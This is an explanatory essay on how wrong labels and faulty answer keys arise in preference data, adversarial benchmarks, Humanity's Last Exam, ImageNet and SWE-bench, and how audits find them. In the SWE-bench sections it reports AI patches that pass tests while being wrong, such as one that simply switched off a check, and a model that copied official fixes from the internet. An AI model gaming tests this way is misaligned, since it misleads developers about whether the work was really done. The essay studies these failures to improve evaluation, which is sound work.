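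In a system like AERO, a preference that the committee members share can also produce wrong training labels. When their votes on a prompt are similar, the committee labels the pair of answers it is most confident about. In the example, it would label the padded explanation as better, and the language model would learn from that label. Singhal and colleagues never train the committee on its own labels, which stops it from reinforcing its own errors. Outside labels on other pairs may weaken the preference for length, but only if those pairs include long answers that were judged worse than shorter ones.

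### Dividing pairs between people and AI annotators

AERO uses routing, in which people or a trusted stand-in label some pairs and an AI labels the rest. A routing rule can reserve part of its budget for finding confident errors.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) chooses which pairs of answers to check for questions with definite answers. The model answers each question eight times, and the most and least common answers form a pair. A trusted judge, GPT-5 with the answer key, checks 300 pairs per round. Some are pairs on which the eight answers varied most, and others are pairs on which the model answered consistently but whose questions differ most from those it is known to have answered correctly. In the last round, 83–87% of the consistent answers picked this way were wrong, compared with 70–74% when the method picked the least consistent answers in the same group.

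The full method also trains on pairs that the model labels itself and on new questions that the model writes. The table separates the effect of these additions from that of choosing what the judge checks. It shows the percentage of questions a Llama model answered correctly after four rounds, or 1,200 checked pairs.

| Test | Random choice | CoAct's choice only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34.6 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
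| Competition mathematics | 12.1 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.0 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the extra training data. Choosing the checks mattered more in physics, where it accounted for about 60% of the gain over random choice.

Human labels can also guide AI annotators towards a reward model's weak points. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for AI annotators to label, using human-labelled examples as a guide. Because this method compares the reward model with people, it can expose a preference for longer answers that all the models share. In a second stage, software processed tens of millions of pairs without human checks and kept any existing label that the reward model confidently supported. This stage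 would not detect a shared preference that survived the first.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest saving in human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the developers train a reward model on these labels. If the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the software reverses it automatically. People label the pairs where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o's label less strongly or only slightly supports it. The developers then train a new reward model and repeat the process.

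They tested the method on 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and 93,000 pairs of summaries. The random baseline used as many human labels as the method (6% of the chatbot pairs and 7% of the summary pairs), and GPT-4o labelled the rest. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's output after this training to its output before.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
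|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, the human labels already came with the datasets, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% of those for summaries. The win rate for chatbot answers was 55.7% with the changed labels and 51.0% with the original ones, so many of the reversed labels may have been mistakes. Others may have recorded a minority's preference. The experiment therefore tested routing to annotators who were far more consistent than real ones, and a project that pays for only 6% of the labels could not clean them this way.

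### When people disagree with each other

Pairs that divide a committee of AI judges also tend to divide people. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three AI judges compare corrections of ungrammatical text. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. People agreed with each other less often on the split pairs. When people reached a consensus, it matched the AI majority on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. A split among the AI judges was therefore a sign that the AI label might be wrong and that one person's label would be a less reliable correction.

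This may be why selection that works with simulated raters fails with real ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, no active selection method beat its random version when a crowd supplied the labels. None of the methods predicted the crowd's choices well. The study suggests that the raters may have had several sets of preferences, which its methods could not represent.

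Some disagreement is noise. A rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button, and would choose differently on a second, careful look. Collecting more labels reduces this noise, and active learning theory predicts how many more are needed. If nine people in ten recognise the sound advice in the example, the majority of three raters picks it 97% of the time.

Other disagreement reflects real differences in taste or values, such as when one person wants blunt comments on a poem and another wants encouragement, and neither side is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined datasets of human choices and traced most disagreements to causes such as unclear tasks and answer style rather than noise. They also found that standard reward models failed to account for these differences. The 2017 method likewise treated disagreement as noise, assuming that people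 answer at random 10% of the time.

A few extra labels may not distinguish the two kinds. If people are evenly split about the poem, three raters will be unanimous one time in four. Asking the same people again helps, because someone who made a slip will often change their answer, while someone with a settled preference will usually repeat it.

This distinction is hard for software to make from the predictions alone. AERO drops pairs for which its committee members' individual predictions are close to 50%. It calculates an uncertainty score for each member, which is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.33 for one of 90% or 10%, and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. The average for the comments on the poem is 0.45, so AERO would keep that pair. The filter works only after the members have learned to predict that people are divided. It made little difference in the experiments, where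 the outside model always gave the same answer to the same question.

Even a perfectly fitted reward model loses information about how people's values differ. If people are evenly split between the two sets of comments on the poem, both sets get the same score, just like two answers that nobody can tell apart. If 60% prefer the blunt comments, those score 0.4 points higher, and a language model trained only to maximise the score will always be blunt, including with the other 40%. More labels would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the model still wouldn't know which comments a particular user prefers. For that, developers need to record who gave each label, or have the model ask its users what they want.

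## Questions kept because models got them wrong

Most of the rules described so far select from existing cases. A developer who wants a harder dataset can instead pay people to write new questions and keep only those where a model's answer differs from the writer's. The dataset then treats the writer's answer as correct. This produces questions that current models get wrong, but it also keeps questions that the model got right and the writer got wrong.

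### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, recruited people online to write statements that a model would get wrong:

1. The writer receives a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a statement for which that answer is right.
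2. The model answers, and the writer sees the probability it gave each option.
3. If the model gives the intended answer, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model gives a different answer, two other people judge the statement, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree.
5. The statement counts as a confirmed model error if two of these people agree with the writer. If two of them agree on another answer, theirs replaces the writer's.

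For example, one passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The model accepted the writer's statement that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat, but the writer considered the statement incorrect. Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, and the other thought the passage left the matter open.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new statements and started again with new passages. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018, and the later rounds used groups of models based on its successor, RoBERTa. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. The percentages in the first three rows of the table are shares of all the statements people wrote.

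| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and writer gave different answers | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Checkers confirmed the writer's answer | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Checkers did not confirm it | 11.4% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Unconfirmed share of the differences | 38% | 51% | 51% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The rate of confirmed model errors fell by more than half after the first round, and it would have fallen further if the third round had not added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. The share of statements with an unconfirmed answer fell much less, so by the second round these made up about half of all disagreements between model and writer. Some were mistakes by the writer and others were ambiguous statements. Without the checkers, about half of the later test questions would have had a doubtful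 answer. An expert who examined 500 confirmed errors from each round still judged 3–4% to be ambiguous or debatable.

Training on the new statements made the models better at judging others like them. RoBERTa's score on the third test set rose from 22% to 44% when its training data included all three rounds, and its scores on ordinary NLI tests did not fall. The third test set was still hard, since guessing would score 33%.

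### Training on questions that fooled a model

A better score on questions written to fool models does not show that writing such questions produces better training data than writing ordinary ones. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in a randomised experiment. Three groups of online workers wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. One group wrote ordinary questions. The other two saw a model's answers and earned a bonus for every question the model got wrong, enough to double their pay if it got all five wrong.

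They then built three training sets of equal size, about 11,300 questions each, from the same passages. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions by the same writers, including ones that hadn't fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Random selection from writers trying to fool BERT | Only questions that fooled BERT |
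|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, also written to fool a model | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| News (NewsQA) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the two tests built in a similar way and usually hurt on the others. BERT itself did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones. The same people wrote both sets of questions in the last two columns, so comparing them shows the effect of the filter apart from that of the writers' incentive. Keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on every test in the table except the first.

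One likely reason is sampling bias. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus stopped asking for them. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT. Wrong answers may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

The result may depend on stopping early. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI writing instead of one, but on ten passages so that the models could improve quickly. Some workers wrote without a model, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other people labelled each statement without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers kept it only if all three, or four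 out of five, agreed. They discarded 30% of the statements written without a model and 37% of those written against the retrained model.

Researchers wrote about 1,000 test statements, without using a model, to compare the resulting models. The model trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, but then improved more slowly. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against a changing opponent was right on 84.4% of the test and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People were right on 93.2%. Writers facing the changing opponent used more varied and complex sentences as a result, but each statement cost about twice as much.

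This advantage did not carry over to two outside test sets, where the models from all three methods scored about the same as the starting model. Many rounds can therefore cover the hard cases in a narrow area, but the experiment doesn't show that they make a model better at the task in general.

### A test of one model's weaknesses

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that using the filter to build a test rewards models for making different errors from the filtering model, even if they make just as many. The filter also removes questions that test skills the filtering model has mastered, so a new model that lacks those skills loses no points.

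Suppose the filtering model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model A also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 10 of them are in the test, so it scores 90%. Model B gets only 60 wrong, but 50 of them are in the test, so it scores 50%. The test ranks A far above B, even though B answers more of the 1,000 questions correctly.

After BERT and RoBERTa had trained on the first round of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa was right on 91% of an ordinary NLI test and BERT on 86%. But on the second round's test, which consists of statements that had fooled RoBERTa, BERT scored 33% and RoBERTa 19%. BERT did no better than guessing, but it still beat the better model on questions chosen for that model's failures. A later study reached the conclusion in its title, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021).

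Bowman and Dahl prefer larger tests that cover the whole task and have more reliable answers. They see a place for contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool, because which questions count then doesn't depend on a single system.

The models in these early experiments had a few hundred million parameters, and untrained writers could fool them within minutes. Later projects have kept the method but use specialists to write the questions and several leading models to filter them. Using several models weakens the objection that a test targets one of them, but it doesn't remove questions with a wrong answer key, because every model can be marked wrong on those.

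### Why better models leave more human mistakes

The share of human mistakes among the disagreements depends on how often each side is wrong. Let h be the human's error rate and m the model's, and suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the errors are independent. Only the human is wrong on a share h(1 − m) of questions, and only the model is wrong on m(1 − h). The human is therefore wrong in this share of the disagreements:

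h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

The table applies the formula to 10,000 questions and a careful human who gets 2% of them wrong.

| Model's error rate | Only the model wrong | Only the human wrong | Share of disagreements in which the human is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

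As the model improves, human mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements because the model makes fewer errors, not because the human gets worse. The number of human mistakes in the third column hardly changes once the model is fairly good. The human and the model are equally likely to be at fault when their error rates are equal. Once the model's error rate falls below the human's, a dataset built from disagreements consists mostly of the human's mistakes, and a model trained on it would learn them.

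Adversarial NLI shows the same pattern across its rounds. Confirmed model errors fell from 18% of statements to about 8%, while unconfirmed answers fell only from 11% to about 9%. The match is loose because an unconfirmed answer is not always wrong, and writers who need more tries to fool a better model may write more ambiguous statements.

If the human and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the share of disagreements in which the human is wrong moves further from one half. With error rates of 2% for the human and 10% for the model, and both wrong on 1% of questions, the human is wrong in 10% of disagreements, compared with 15.5% if their errors were independent. If the model's error rate is 1% and both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, the human's share rises from 67% to 75%.

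A second person can remove most of these mistakes by answering the disputed questions independently. In the row where the model's error rate is 1%, if the second person also gets 2% wrong at random and the developer keeps only questions on which the two people agree, about 96 model errors and 4 human mistakes remain, so about 4% of the kept questions have a wrong answer. But if the writer's mistakes are ones that half of all people would make, 99 of them pass the check and again make up about half of the kept questions. The second person also has to work out the answer without seeing the writer's solution, because someone who reads it and finds it plausible may accept a mistake that they would not have made alone.

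### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applied the filter to questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data for AI development, created it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions in over 100 subjects, each with a detailed solution and a short answer that software could check.

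Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models. A free-response question passed if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions against a set of criteria and suggested improvements. The final set, which includes 2,500 public questions, was chosen in a second round of review. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

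When the organisers tested the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. They note that these scores are low partly because of how they chose the questions. GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%.

The formula for questions with two possible answers does not fit this test, because about three quarters of the questions have free-form answers. A model will almost never give the same wrong answer as the writer, so nearly every question with a wrong answer passes the filter. The share of wrong answers among the questions that pass is then about h/d, where h is the writers' error rate and d is the share of all questions that pass.

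For HLE, d was about 13,000 out of 70,000, or 19%. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer, those 3,500 questions would make up about 27% of the ones that passed. The filter alone would have raised the share of wrong answers more than fivefold. If better models had let only 10% of attempts through, the same 3,500 would have been half of what remained. These estimates are rough, because revisions of one question could count as several attempts, and the expert reviews should have removed some of the mistakes.

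One mistake that survived concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. The question asked what fraction of the time the first model should accept the draft if both models are identical. The released answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and checking. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong, and the question would have passed a filter that keeps questions models get wrong.

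### What the audits found

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points), and blamed the incentives that had produced the questions. The audit combined expert review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

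Scale AI, one of the organisers, had already offered the public rewards for reporting major mistakes in the questions and answers soon after the launch. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers revised their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and reported a new check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's approach.

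Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must agree to overturn an answer. Requiring several protects correct answers that depend on an obscure paper only one expert knows, but it also protects wrong answers when only one expert knows the paper that refutes them. Both figures are far above the 2% error rate in the example of a careful human.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried to solve the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. When a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections that kept its original purpose, and experts chose between the corrections or combined them.

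| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as released | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure overstates how many answers were wrong. Some corrections only repaired notation or the explanation, and about half of the answers outside the first group were valid. Many questions in engineering and the humanities remained uncertain because Zhai and colleagues could not verify them reliably. But definite mistakes were also common. Outside the first group, 37% of the mathematics questions and 38% of those in biology and medicine had a wrong answer.

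Score gains after correction give another estimate of how many questions were faulty. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found average gains of 7–10 percentage points on the corrected version. The gains were 30–40 points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the test, similar to the share found in the audits of chemistry and biology.

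This estimate is not fully independent of the models, because they helped identify suspicious questions and suggest corrections. A correction that wrongly adopted a popular model answer would also raise scores. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the eight tested. However, experts made the final decision on every correction.

The audits support the prediction that a filter based on model failures collects human mistakes, but they can't show how many the filter added. Questions this difficult would contain many mistakes even without the filter. To measure its effect, the organisers could have specialists check a random sample of the rejected questions. If the filter is responsible, the writers' answers should be wrong much less often in that sample, because a model had independently reached the same answers.

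Wrong official answers also distort the test's measurement of improving models. Suppose 18% of the official answers were wrong and a model never happened to match one of them. Those answers would account for about 18% of GPT-4o's apparent errors, 24% of GPT-5's, and 60% for a model that scored 70%. A perfect model would score 82%, and all of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the test.

A model's confidence can help find these mistakes. Zhai and colleagues report a strong association between the models' confidence and errors in the original questions or answers. When a strong model confidently contradicts an official answer, people should check that answer before counting a model error. Confidence alone doesn't prove the official answer wrong. The early models were also highly confident on HLE while getting more than nine in ten questions wrong, far more than mistakes in the test could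 explain.

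## Answer keys and coding tests: checking failures but not passes

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels in existing datasets. It flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions, so people can check only those.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described the method for data sorted into categories, such as photographs of animals:

1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the rest. Repeat with different parts until every image has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
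2. For each category, take the images people gave that label and average the probability the model gives the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each image, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them. Flag the image if this category differs from its label.

Suppose the threshold is 60% for jaguars and 80% for cheetahs. The method flags a picture labelled "leopard" if the model gives "jaguar" a probability of 65%, but not if it gives "cheetah" 65%, because the model usually gives "cheetah" a higher probability than that when the picture shows one.

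### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They first estimated how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many, starting with the labels the model contradicted most strongly. Five online workers judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where workers judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers kept it.

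On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as wrong, with rates ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels as wrong. These errors affect about 6% of the test's 50,000 photographs. For 1,428 of them, most workers chose the model's label instead. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers could not agree.

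Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 image models almost unchanged, because the 1,428 images with corrected labels are only about 3% of the test. On those images alone, the ranking almost reversed. The large network NASNet came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if such images made up 9% of it.

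The way the images were chosen may exaggerate this reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged them, and the set includes only those where people agreed with its prediction rather than the label. The corrected labels therefore favour ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and probably any similar network. This is the opposite of the bias Bowman and Dahl object to in tests built from one model's errors.

### The labels that nobody checked

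The count of wrong labels is a lower bound because it leaves out shared errors, where the model has learned the labellers' mistake.

To find out how much they had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged images and 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The experts spent 67 seconds per image on average, compared with the online workers' five.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
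|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, model's suggestion right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels fit | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label fits | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| All label errors | 41.4% | 16.0% |

Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a faulty label, but there were about eight times as many unflagged images, and a 16% error rate among them amounts to roughly 7,100 faulty labels. Adding these brings ImageNet's error rate to about 20%, more than three times the first figure. More than half of the extra errors are photographs that fit two labels, such as those showing two objects. Counting only plainly wrong labels would give a much lower rate, but many of those labels were still unflagged.

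### Tasks that a model kept failing

In programming, the answer key is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that everything else still works. The patch has to pass all of them.

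The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that is also correct. The tests may also accept a wrong fix, which is in effect an error shared by the model and the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the human review that produced the collection in 2024. Three engineers looked at each of 1,699 tasks, aiming to find those where correct solutions would be marked wrong, and the company kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit for the same problem. The company's model o3 had attempted each of the 500 tasks 64 times, and the audit covered the 138 (27.6%) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

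They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem under another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

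The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole collection. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a strong model keeps failing. The selection also tends to miss tasks with the opposite fault, where the tests accept almost anything, because o3 would have passed them nearly every time and the engineers would never have seen them.

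OpenAI did investigate one kind of undeserved pass. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the leading models it tested could recall the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. But its audit did not report how many passing patches were wrong. OpenAI published no corrected scores and stopped using the benchmark.

### Patches that passed and were wrong

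Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, instead examined 877 passing patches by three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then compared each patch with the developers' fix, using a language model to write tests that one would pass and the other fail. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. In one case, a user had complained that a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The AI's patch fixed this by switching off the check, so the program also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.

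This applies a disagreement rule to passes, and as elsewhere, a difference was not always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on 51 because the description didn't specify the correct behavior. They estimate that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these patches had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. If all undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

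How many wrong passes researchers find also depends on how hard they look. *UTBoost* (2025) used tests written by a language model, repaired the software that reads test results, and found 169 wrongly passing patches. Correcting these changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively. It added tests for code that the old tests never ran. It also used a language model to write faulty versions of the official fix that still passed, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth, whereas the *UTBoost* tests had lowered its score by only one point.

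Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In one task, the new tests used a number as the password instead of text. The official fix converts the number to text, but 25 patches didn't, so they failed. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but an engineer might object that the task description didn't call for the conversion. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by loosening any new test that rejected a harmless variation of the official fix.

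METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) sets a higher standard. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI patches for three of the projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68.

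After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down about half of the passing AI patches. The models' approval rates were on average 24 points below their test scores. Some of the rejections were for untidy code or ignoring a project's conventions, so not every rejected patch was wrong. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

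METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 19%. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which looked for faulty tests among tasks that a strong model kept failing, because a task can have a faulty test and still receive mostly bad patches.

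### How a one-sided audit changes the score

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. Suppose also that 44 of the 400 passing patches are wrong, which is the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated, and that 20 of the 100 failed patches are correct. The table shows the score after people correct every mistake they find.

| Results that people check | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.0% |
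| Failures only | 20 more correct | 84.0% |
| Passes only | 44 fewer correct | 71.2% |
| Both | 20 more and 44 fewer | 75.2% |

Checking failures can only raise the score, because the only possible correction is from fail to pass, and checking passes can only lower it. In this example, the true score is 75.2%, and correcting the failures alone moves the measured score from 80% to 84%. The measured score becomes less accurate because the mistaken fails had partly offset the mistaken passes. Medical laboratories introduce the same bias when they retest only the samples on which two tests differ.

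Discarding faulty tasks has a similar effect to correcting them. If people remove the 20 tasks whose tests rejected a correct solution, the model has passed 400 of the remaining 480 and scores 83.3%.

Confident learning is one-sided in the same way. People chose the model's label for 1,428 ImageNet photographs, and each of these corrections turns an apparent error by that model into a right answer. Photographs where the model matched a wrong label stay in the test and still count as right answers.

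### Failures become rare before wrong passes do

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This audit did count tests that were too weak. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgement found it in 4.1%. But the engineers saw only the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, which relied partly on records of failed attempts, so they may have missed weak tests on tasks that models usually passed.

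Datacurve, which built a rival benchmark, audited SWE-bench Pro's pass and fail verdicts. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that about a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong.

Dan, Da and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks in the collection, repaired 391, discarded 89, and published the revised version in October 2026 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Of those discarded, 33 had tests that were too weak, and 22 had tests that required something the description never stated. They also found passes that no test could have exposed as invalid, because one leading model had copied the official fix from the internet on 351 tasks. After they blocked its access to the site, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

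The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which leaves four failures. Even if all four were caused by faulty tests, correcting them would add only 0.6 percentage points. If 5% of the 638 passes were wrong, that would be about 32 tasks. Auditing failures can therefore reveal almost nothing more about this system, and any substantial error left in its score has to be among the passes.

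### An audit of both sides

Errors in tests matter for training as well as scores, because developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks like these and reward the model when its patch passes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks.

To find tests that reject correct patches, two AI models compared every condition in the tests with the task's description, without data on how often anyone had solved the task. The models then wrote alternative fixes that followed the description. A test counted as faulty only if it actually rejected one of these fixes. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test.

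To find wrong patches that pass the tests, both models judged patches written by a small language model. A patch counted as wrong if both models judged it wrong and a short program showed that it had broken something that worked before. By this measure, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. The figure is too low in that it leaves out fixes that are merely incomplete, but some of the verdicts may be mistaken. When two of the researchers looked at 15 of these patches, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12.

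In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. Of the patches that passed, 19–36% were wrong, whether the model usually passed the task or rarely did. Repeated failure is therefore a good sign that a test is too strict, but a high pass rate does not mean that the passing patches are right.

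Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model on different versions of the data. The gains are averages over two benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Training tasks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 1.4 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 3.9 |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests added | 4.5 |

Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't help, because a task that always gives zero reward teaches the model almost nothing, whether its test is right or wrong. The harmful tasks had faulty tests that some patches happened to pass. In one, the description called for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test required the developers' exact sentence, so the model earned its reward by guessing it.

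The stricter tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed. The further gain of 0.6 points is well within the variation between training runs. The experiment could not have shown whether the model had learned to write fewer wrong patches that pass, because the benchmarks used to measure the gains also accept such patches.

### The cost of a balanced audit

OpenAI's audit had six engineers review each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. Examining the other 362 tasks in the same depth would have taken 2,172 more. Checking a random sample of 138 passing patches would have taken only another 828 reviews, enough to measure an error rate of 11% to within about five percentage points.

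The company could also have checked both failures and passes without paying for more reviews, by splitting the 828 reviews equally between them. With 69 passing patches, the margin of error for that rate would have been about seven points. The company would then have had to weight the results by how common failures and passes are among all the model's attempts, as with any sample that favours some cases.

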